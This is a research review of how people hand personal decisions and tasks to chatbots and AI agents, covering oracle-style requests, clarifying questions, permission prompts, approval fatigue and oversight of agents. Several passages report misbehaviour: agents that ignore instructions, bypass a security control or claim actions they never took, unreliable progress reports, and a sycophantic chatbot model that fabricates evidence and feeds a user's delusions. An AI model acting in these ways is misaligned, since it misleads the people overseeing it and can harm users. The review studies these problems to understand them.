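Cheng, Lam and colleagues divide personal requests into four tasks, and for each they describe an oracle role and a non-oracle role for the chatbot. The table illustrates them with questions from a woman who has a job offer in another city.

| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Interpreter: "Why am I dreading this move?" | Contextualizer: "Why do people often dread moving?" |
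| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Is it selfish of me to go?" | Deliberator: "How might my family see this differently from me?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should I do?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write an email accepting the job." | Editor: "Make my email shorter." |

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign each message to one of the eight roles or to none. Factual questions, fiction, translation and messages in which people only described their feelings counted as none. On a test sample, the model matched each of two human annotators about as closely as the annotators matched each other.

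These categories describe how people ask, not what they do with the answer. The woman who asks "What should I do?" may treat the reply as one opinion among several, and someone who asks for options may take the first on the list. The categories also don't take into account how much is at stake. Asking for an evening plan counts as handing over a decision, just as asking whether to leave a marriage does. An oracle request can therefore be the first step towards delegation, but it isn't evidence that the person went on to delegate the decision.

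### Oracle requests over time

Cheng, Lam and colleagues first looked at two public collections of conversations, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. They took 60,376 prompts from WildChat that had a personal or subjective element and were sent in 2023 and 2024. ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026. About 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted one of the eight roles.

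In both collections, over 90% of the requests about understanding or judging something were oracle requests. For example, people very rarely asked for several ways to read a friend's message. The share was lower for requests about choosing what to do (about 45%) and about what to write (52–56%).

In WildChat, requests to interpret and to judge grew as a share of personal requests, while requests for options fell. When the researchers calculated the shares out of all prompts instead, only the growth in requests to interpret remained statistically significant.

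Public collections may not reflect what people ask in private, so the researchers also built a tool that analysed people's own chat histories. Fifty-two Americans uploaded their histories from ChatGPT or Claude and shared the resulting labels, but not the conversations. The labels covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among the personal requests, the oracle share rose steadily over time (correlation 0.80).

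The rise is less certain than it appears from that number. Oracle requests went from 7.3% of all messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but this trend was not statistically significant. The first period contains only 82 messages from three people, so 7.3% is about six messages. The last contains 23,714 messages from all 52 people. Part of the rise may come from new people entering the data, not from the same people asking differently. Cheng, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in users' behaviour from changes in the models or in who was using them. They also recruited only people who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters, so oracle requests are probably more common in this data than among typical users.

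The donated data are much fuller for the last two years, and they show a more uneven pattern in what people handed over. The odds that a message about work or study asked the chatbot to decide something rose by about 35% a year, but there was no such rise for messages about relationships. In both areas, requests for a judgement became more common and requests to write something became less common. The odds of a writing request fell by about 59% a year for relationships.

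### What people think they ask for

Before uploading their histories, the 52 donors ranked the ways they had used AI in the past six months by frequency. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked asking AI to decide what to do fourth, but it was the most common use in the histories. They ranked asking for information to help make a judgement second, when it was actually second to last.

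Cheng, Lam and colleagues conclude that people are often unaware that they use AI as an oracle. But the donors may have remembered their requests and described them differently. Someone who types "Should I take the job?" and then thinks about the reply for a week could truthfully say that AI helped her think through possible next steps, which was roughly how the survey described the strategist role. People may also be embarrassed to say that they let AI decide what they should do.

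When the donors saw the analysis, 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 said about the right amount and four said less than they wanted to. When asked what they would change, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle. The tool had labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and these labels may have made oracle use sound worse. The researchers did not check whether the donors later changed their habits.

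### Talking to an AI and to a supposed person

To find out why people make oracle requests, Cheng, Lam and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apply for an ambitious job or contact someone they had lost touch with. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but their partner was an AI told to play a person. Both groups talked to the same three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

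Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed person. In the AI group, 65.4% of people sent at least one oracle request, compared with 51.2% in the other group.

This gap could come from what people believed about their partner or from the replies, since the models wrote differently when they played a person. The first messages help separate these explanations because people wrote them before seeing any reply. Oracle requests made up 29.7% of first messages in the AI group and 26.4% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each conversation lasted six to eight turns. If everyone sent seven messages, oracle requests made up about 18% of the later messages to the AI and about 9% of those to the supposed person.

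Most of the gap therefore appeared after the replies began, which suggests that the AI's usual way of answering led people to hand over more. But the gap could also arise because people feel free to keep questioning an AI, while they feel obliged to take an interest in a person. To rule that out, researchers would have to show both groups the same replies and change only the label.

Talking to an AI led people to make almost twice as many oracle requests, but the two groups moved about equally far from the choice they had been leaning towards, with no detectable difference. People who made at least one oracle request did move further than people who made none, but they may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

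How people see AI may also affect whether they send oracle requests. Before the conversation, participants in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI, and those whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of sending an oracle request. The researchers did not vary these views, so the link may reflect other differences between people, such as how much they already used AI for advice.

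### Chatbots that take a position

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's answers affect later requests comes from the three-week trial described earlier, in which researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of its participants. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

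The differences are small. Participants sent an average of 94 messages each, so a difference of one percentage point means about one more oracle request per person over three weeks.

The flattering and challenging chatbots had opposite attitudes but almost the same effect. Agreement with the user can't explain this, since the challenging chatbot contradicted people. Both took a position, whereas the balanced chatbot was neither for nor against the user. People may learn from a chatbot's answers what kind of question it will settle, and the changes in their requests fit this idea. The challenging chatbot commented on whether people's behaviour was acceptable, and they increasingly asked it for judgements. People with the flattering chatbot increasingly asked for interpretations of themselves and others.

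Cheng, Lam and colleagues also report that oracle use rose significantly over the three weeks with the flattering chatbot but not with the balanced one. The correlations with time were 0.62 for the flattering chatbot and 0.40 for the balanced one. With about 12 sessions to compare, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the result doesn't show that flattery made oracle use rise faster.

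### Do people change how they ask?

A good answer can also lead to a larger request. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to write an email rescheduling a meeting. She follows a usable but bland draft with another routine request, but after an excellent one she asks for help with something more delicate, such as explaining her concerns about the team's direction. In Li's hypothetical numbers, the better model succeeds less often over the two requests (81% against 87%) because users bring it harder ones. The example doesn't show how often answers affect what people hand over next.

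Studies of real conversations suggest that individuals are slow to change how they ask chatbots for things. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that their ways of asking formed quickly and then stabilised, although some changed when a new version of the model arrived. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that people who became heavy users already asked differently from others early on. Individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed little, though their messages became 6–10% more complex. This is another reason to suspect that the rise in the donated histories partly reflects which people were in the data.

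Prompts may still change across the whole population. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. The share that left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points. For example, a user might paste in a message from her sister without saying what the model should do with it. The model then has to infer whether the user wants several interpretations of the message, a judgment of her sister or a reply to send.

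By contrast, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that instructions tend to become more specific over time, but this is based on a reading of only 30 pairs of prompts. Neither comparison followed the same people, so the differences could come from new users or new tasks.

Repeated use may also make people more willing to take a chatbot's advice, even if they keep asking in the same way. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. Participants became slightly more willing to take its advice and rated it as more competent from one session to the next, whether or not their version of the chatbot used personal information. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. But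 everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show how these attitudes would have changed without one.

### Telling the model what the user wants

If answers that settle the matter lead people to make more oracle requests, developers might reduce oracle use by changing the answers. Cheng, Lam and colleagues call an answer oracular if it directly supplies the interpretation, decision or script. A chatbot that answers this way might advise the woman to accept the job offer. It could instead tell her about rents in the new city or ask what she would miss most, and leave the choice to her. Either answer could be kind or cold in tone.

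The researchers took prompts that had originally received oracular answers and added a short note about the user's goal to each. The note said that the user wanted a fast answer, wanted to learn, or wanted to work the matter out for herself, which the researchers call self-discovery. The self-discovery note consistently made answers less oracular, the learning note did so slightly, and the fast-answer note made them more oracular. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals did not significantly help.

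In another version, the model first had to choose which of the three goals the user had. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the fast answer for 49–58% of prompts, while four much smaller models chose it for 0–8%. The larger models may often have been right, since someone who types "What should I do?" may well want a quick answer, but nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted. The result still suggests that a user who wants help with her own thinking should say so, because the model may otherwise treat her prompt as a request for a decision.

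The researchers also gave the four smaller models further training with direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to produce the preferred kind. In each of the 6,821 training examples, the preferred answer was less oracular. The training reduced oracular answers about as much as prompting did, and the retrained models asked more clarifying questions.

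However, when the researchers rated the quality of the answers with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, the models that had become least oracular scored lowest. A reward model may underrate a helpful question because it favors immediate answers. Some of the new answers may also have been unhelpful.

Human raters were more evenly divided. In one test, 198 people each read ten prompts and chose between an original answer and one from a retrained model. Raters who picked the answer they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. Raters who imagined they wanted to develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time.

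Cheng, Lam and colleagues conclude that chatbots may serve people's immediate preferences better than their longer-term goals. The gap between the groups was only seven points, and the statistical test treated each person's ten choices as if they came from ten different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The raters were also reading strangers' questions, and people facing their own decisions might care more about getting a definite answer or about reaching it themselves. The researchers cite *Who's in Charge?* (2026) as evidence that users can give higher approval to conversations in which the chatbot takes over, for example by writing a personal message for them.

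### Clarifying questions can make people check less

A chatbot can involve users more by asking about their preferences before it answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or buying a smart lock, with three fixed requirements per task. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan, and gave the others a plan straight away.

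One of the three plans met all the requirements, and each of the other two broke one. In the smart-lock task, for instance, a participant might say she would rather install the lock herself. The flawed plan would respect that wish but include a lock that took two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake without looking anything up.

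| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and flawed plans, by similar amounts, much as explanations did in the experiment with factual questions. People felt better understood and did less checking, but their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

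Part of the higher acceptance was reasonable. Without the questions, the assistant had picked between the preferences at random, so its plans suited people less well. Participants asked for a change because of a personal preference in 19% of cases without questions and 11% with them. Zheng and colleagues also looked at only the paragraph with the mistake, and found that people kept it 57% of the time without questions and 66% with them, which was not a significant difference.

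Within the group that answered questions, people kept the faulty paragraph 72% of the time when it dealt with something the assistant had asked about, and 59% when it dealt with something else. This comparison is stronger evidence of a side effect. People may have felt that the lock installation was settled because they had already discussed it, or they may have seen that the paragraph matched their wishes and stopped reading. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

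The stakes of these plans were low, and people may read more carefully when they are deciding whether to move to another city. But the results show that a user can take part in a conversation without keeping control of the decision. She can answer several questions about herself and then accept the recommendation with less thought than if the chatbot had asked nothing.

### When a model hands the decision back

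A chatbot can also decline to make a decision for someone. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models support people's ability to direct their own lives. In one test, 500 simulated users asked a model to make an important decision for them and said they would act on its reply. Models consistently handed such decisions back in early trials, so the researchers added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress.

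With those reasons included, the 25 models scored an average of 39% on this test. Anthropic's models averaged 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Models from the same company also differed widely, with OpenAI's ranging from 2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 49% for o3. The scores are based on points, so they don't measure the share of decisions that the models handed back. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

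The change between the early trials and the final test suggests that users can get a decision from a model that would otherwise avoid giving one by explaining why they need it. People under stress already have such reasons. One donor in the study of oracle use wrote that she tended to let AI decide when she was stressed or facing big decisions, and to work things out herself when life was calmer.

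*HumanAgencyBench* also gives models credit for asking clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models almost never asked any, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Sturgeon and colleagues treat these questions as generally giving users more control, because the model can then act on what they want. The smart lock experiment suggests that the questions can also make users less likely to notice when the model doesn't act on what they want.

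Pushing the decision back to the user doesn't always help either. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that left the thinking to the participant but asked for a decision at every step. People who were asked for more decisions had more doubts afterwards. People who answered the same questions in a journal showed no such harm. The paper recommends that an agent ask for a decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer.

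### The case for direct advice

Many people want some direction. When the 52 donors said how they would like AI to respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told what to do. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly concede that an experienced user may know her request is vague and still prefer an immediate answer, based on the model's best guess, to a clarifying question.

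Asking a chatbot for a decision can also help someone discover her own view. Cheng, Lam and colleagues cite research on coin flips, in which people's reactions to the result reflected what they already wanted. A woman who feels disappointed when a chatbot tells her to turn down a job learns that she probably wants it, and she can still accept it. The researchers argue that chatbots are less useful for this than coins or ancient oracles because a specific and confident answer leaves less for the user to interpret, though their study didn't test this. A chatbot that lists options can also influence the decision through which options it includes and how it describes them.

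The advice itself may be good. *When AI Gives Advice* describes two studies with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. A direct answer from a chatbot could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise ask strangers online, or nobody.

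*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the advice was about something consequential or hard to reverse, over 60% said they had followed it.

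People were very willing to act on the advice, and there was little sign that it hurt them. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a safety filter replaced those before anyone saw them. But straight after the conversation, people who got the advice had slightly lower well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups were about the same. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only show that motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better.

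Well-being is a limited test of advice, because a person may feel no happier two weeks after booking a medical appointment even if booking it was the right decision. The trial also lacked a group that faced the same problems without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better or worse alone.

Luettgau and colleagues also randomly varied whether the chatbot was told to give actionable advice or more general advice. This made no clear difference to how many people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards, which is some evidence against both the idea that more direct advice is harmful and the idea that it helps. However, the instructions only slightly changed how many concrete suggestions the chatbot made, so the two groups received fairly similar advice.

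## What changes when the chatbot acts as well as answers?

A user who gets advice from a chatbot still has to act on it, which gives her a last chance to reconsider. An agent removes that step because it is a model with tools that let it edit files, run programs, send messages or buy things, so a mistake can take effect before she has read anything. Accepting an answer is a single decision about a text in front of her, whereas delegating to an agent means authorizing a series of actions in advance, and she may see only some of them.

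### Handing over a sequence of actions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how much people hand over to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A language model classified about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An instruction typically set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

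People who seemed to know their subject well delegated more work at a time. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, yet experts' sessions were about twice as likely to end in success that could be confirmed from the record, for example by passing tests. Letting an agent do a lot between instructions is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness.

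The more steps a task has, the more chances there are for an error to affect the rest of it. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any error spoils the result, it will correctly complete a 10-step task about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. A user who judges the agent by the few steps she sees will overestimate how often it gets the whole task right.

### Competent work that nobody approved

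Users can also dislike an action that an agent carried out well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this reaction "delegation regret". They had 20 computer-science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. After each task, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

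In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the user first. Average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. The rating for wanting to be asked first was 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the other tasks. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but had still expected a chance to review it.

The highest-stakes task, checking which version of an assignment to submit, did not produce this reaction. The agent only gave an opinion, which the student could check. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want a say mainly when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. However, the students also rated the email task the least successful of the five, so part of the lost trust may be due to the quality of the email. No group got a preview, so the study can't show how much one would have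 helped.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

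The rise in automatic approval could mean that people become complacent after the agent has worked well for a while. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. People who approve every action seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one when prompted, while people who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it.

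This explains the rise in interruptions, but it also makes them weaker evidence that users are watching closely. Suppose a new user steps in on 15 of every 100 turns, refusing an action on ten and interrupting on five. After she turns on automatic approval, she interrupts on nine. Her interruptions have almost doubled, but she steps in less often overall. To tell whether users have become more vigilant or are just interrupting where they once refused, researchers would need to count refusals and interruptions together and check whether something was going wrong each time.

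Users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching mistakes. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections on only about 3% of turns. This low rate doesn't prove complacency, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and users can inspect the result afterwards.

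Other differences between new and experienced users may contribute. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may simply have changed a default they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions have found the agent useful enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

People can also have good reason to supervise an agent less when it improves. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

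### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without reading. But the approval rate hardly distinguishes careful users from careless ones, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. If two commands in 100 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all commands. Someone who refuses three in 100 at random approves 97%, and lets through almost all of the dangerous ones.

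Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they push back on some requests for approval. This doesn't show that they neglect the others, since users may reject a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of inattention. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers were not working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

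Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. A full comparison would also need the share of safe commands that the testers and the software each blocked, since a filter that blocked every command would block 100% of the dangerous ones.

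Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, so the earlier figures on experience reflect a time when users had to choose automatic approval. The 97% figure also leaves out people who had already switched the prompts off. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

If real users catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, they lose little protection when they stop approving each step. That makes switching to monitoring easier to defend, as long as people can spot problems that way.

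### Can people spot an agent's mistakes?

Agents usually produce a record of their steps, but people can find it hard to use. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks still ended with a wrong result. One participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two.

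For the last study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the display, participants found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though with 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. An orderly list of steps may reassure people in the same way as a fluent explanation or finished-looking work. Claude's users question work less when it looks finished. A sensible plan can still fail at one step, and a summary of the plan won't show that failure.

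### Do people keep risky operations for themselves?

People could limit the damage from such mistakes by doing risky operations by hand. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues tested whether people do this in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026). They gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had no AI assistant, a second could use one freely, and a third was told to rely on it as much as possible. The assistant could carry out the operations itself.

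The researchers expected people to use the assistant less for updating and deleting, which can destroy data. The table shows the estimated average number of messages to the assistant per task in the two groups that had it.

| Operation | Example | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Count users by nationality | 0.39 |
| Create | Write a new post | 0.35 |
| Update | Edit a post | 0.25 |
| Delete | Find and delete a user | 0.39 |

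The differences were not statistically significant, and people used the assistant for deleting about as much as for reading. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because the number of messages doesn't show how carefully someone delegates. A person might send one message to count users but two to delete an account, because she first asks the assistant to confirm the name. The accounts and posts were also part of an experiment, so a wrong deletion would have done participants little harm.

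Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Even telling people to rely on it raised average use only modestly. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, checking of chatbot answers also depended more on the person than on the question.

These results need not contradict the students' strong reaction to the email, because the two studies measured different things. One recorded what people said they wanted after an agent had acted, and the other recorded what people handed over. Someone may be happy for an agent to delete a file and still want to see which file it has chosen. Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews and confirmations into the agent's side of the system, since designers can't assume that users will limit what they delegate.

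### What goes wrong and what users do about it

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is a study of failures in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, found 4,367 that described at least one such failure, and sorted the failures into 23 types.

The most commonly reported problem, at 15.4% of cases, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of cases, departed from the expected course of work in 11.5%, and reported actions they had not taken in 10.3%. These shares measure what people post about, which may differ from what happens most often.

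The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each person read descriptions of five types of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. The failures they rated most serious tended to be the ones they rated hardest to notice. For example, an agent bypassing a security control received one of the highest severity ratings, and only five of the 17 people asked about it said they had experienced it. The true number may be higher, because people can report only the failures they notice.

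People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned to deal with the failure. The result would also fit the finding that people revise their opinion of an AI too slowly after seeing its errors. Or people put off by a failure may have stopped using agents often enough to qualify for the survey.

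Participants also described what they had changed, or would change, in response. The most common longer-term measure, at 36%, was giving the agent different instructions. People often proposed restricting permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and they proposed checking the work themselves when an agent had misreported it. One participant now reads the changes to the code instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, and sets limits on time and repeated attempts.

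People who had experienced a failure favoured new instructions and manual checks, while those who only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting permissions. The survey doesn't show which measures worked. Instructions can fail because the chatbot may ignore them, which was the second most common complaint on Reddit.

### When a model stops to ask

Users would have less to supervise if agents stopped to ask at the right moments. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one important feature. For example, when a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, the proposed action could be to move a picture to the Trash, where she can recover it, or to delete it permanently.

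Three students also judged the scenarios, and the models agreed with the majority 51–73% of the time. This score is a poor measure of whether a model understands when to ask. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, although its decision changed in only nine of 48 pairs.

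How the question was presented also mattered. The models judged 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, for instance with the options in a different order or with no list of options. The share of cases in which the model chose to act varied between formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

Pochampally then had the models carry out the same 48 scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often during these tasks than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging a proposed action. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

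The cause of the drop is unclear from this test because several things changed at once. The models no longer saw the proposed action or any mention of permission, and they had to work out what to do themselves. In some cases they may have chosen a different action that needed no permission. Still, if a model tells a user it would check with her before deleting a file, she can't assume it will do so during a task.

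Clear rules helped the three models tested decide whether to act or ask. When a written policy settled the question, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This gives some support to users who respond to failures by writing better instructions. However, the rules in the test were short and the decisions simple, whereas an agent in a long session may have to apply an instruction many steps after receiving it.

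### Progress reports, questions and trust

What agents report while they work also affects how much users trust them. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use a voice assistant in a simulated car for tasks with several steps, such as finding a contact's address and planning a charging stop. The assistant either announced its plan and results along the way or stayed silent until the end. People felt the assistant was faster and trusted it more when it gave updates. The average increase in trust was 0.38 times the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two conditions, which would mean that about 65% of people trusted it more with updates.

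In interviews, participants said they wanted detailed reports at first, fewer once the system had proved reliable, and detailed reports again for unfamiliar or important tasks. This is reasonable if the reports are accurate, but *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents' progress reports were less reliable midway through a task than at the end. False reports of completed work were also among the most common complaints in the Reddit posts. Updates could therefore raise users' trust without giving them good reason for it.

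Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) as evidence that involving people in an agent's planning does not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

There is less evidence on how an agent's questions affect trust, but people do seem to like being consulted during a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The agents asked for confirmation either only at the end or also at earlier points chosen to save time overall. With the extra checks, people could catch an error before the agent built on it, so they finished 13.5% faster on average. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred working this way. These results don't show whether people trusted the agent more.

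Anthropic reports that Claude Code already asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches about 35% of the time and asks for approval or confirmation 11% of the time. The effect of these questions may depend on their subject. Asking the user to confirm a finished step directs her attention to the work, while asking about her preferences may only make her feel understood. In the experiment with shopping and rental plans, questions about preferences led people to spend less time checking the result.

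## Do chatbot answers and user behaviour reinforce each other?

Most experiments so far study how a chatbot's answers affect the person who reads them, but what that person writes next also affects the chatbot's next answer. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him. If it agrees, he may become surer and make a bolder claim, which the chatbot may also accept. Training adds a slower feedback loop. If he gives the reply a thumbs-up and the developer trains on such ratings, the next version of the model may agree more readily with all users.

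Each loop has several steps, and researchers have mostly tested them one at a time. For example, people can trust flattering chatbots more, and in the three-week trial they sent slightly more oracle requests to the flattering chatbot than to the balanced one. Neither result shows that such effects influence later answers and grow.

### A model of delusional spiralling

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of how a chatbot's answers and a user's messages reinforce each other within a conversation. The model is meant to explain delusional spiralling, in which someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for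 office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

The simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she doesn't know this and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
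2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
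4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous, and a sycophantic reply tells her about a severe allergic reaction. She thinks a report like this has a 60% chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. Her belief that they are dangerous therefore rises from 50% to

*(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%*

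She is now more likely to voice the same worry again. If she does, and the chatbot supports it again, her belief rises to

*(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%*

If she had said in the second round that vaccines are safe, the chatbot would have supported that instead, and her confidence that they are dangerous would have returned to 50%. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues counted reaching 99% as a catastrophic spiral.

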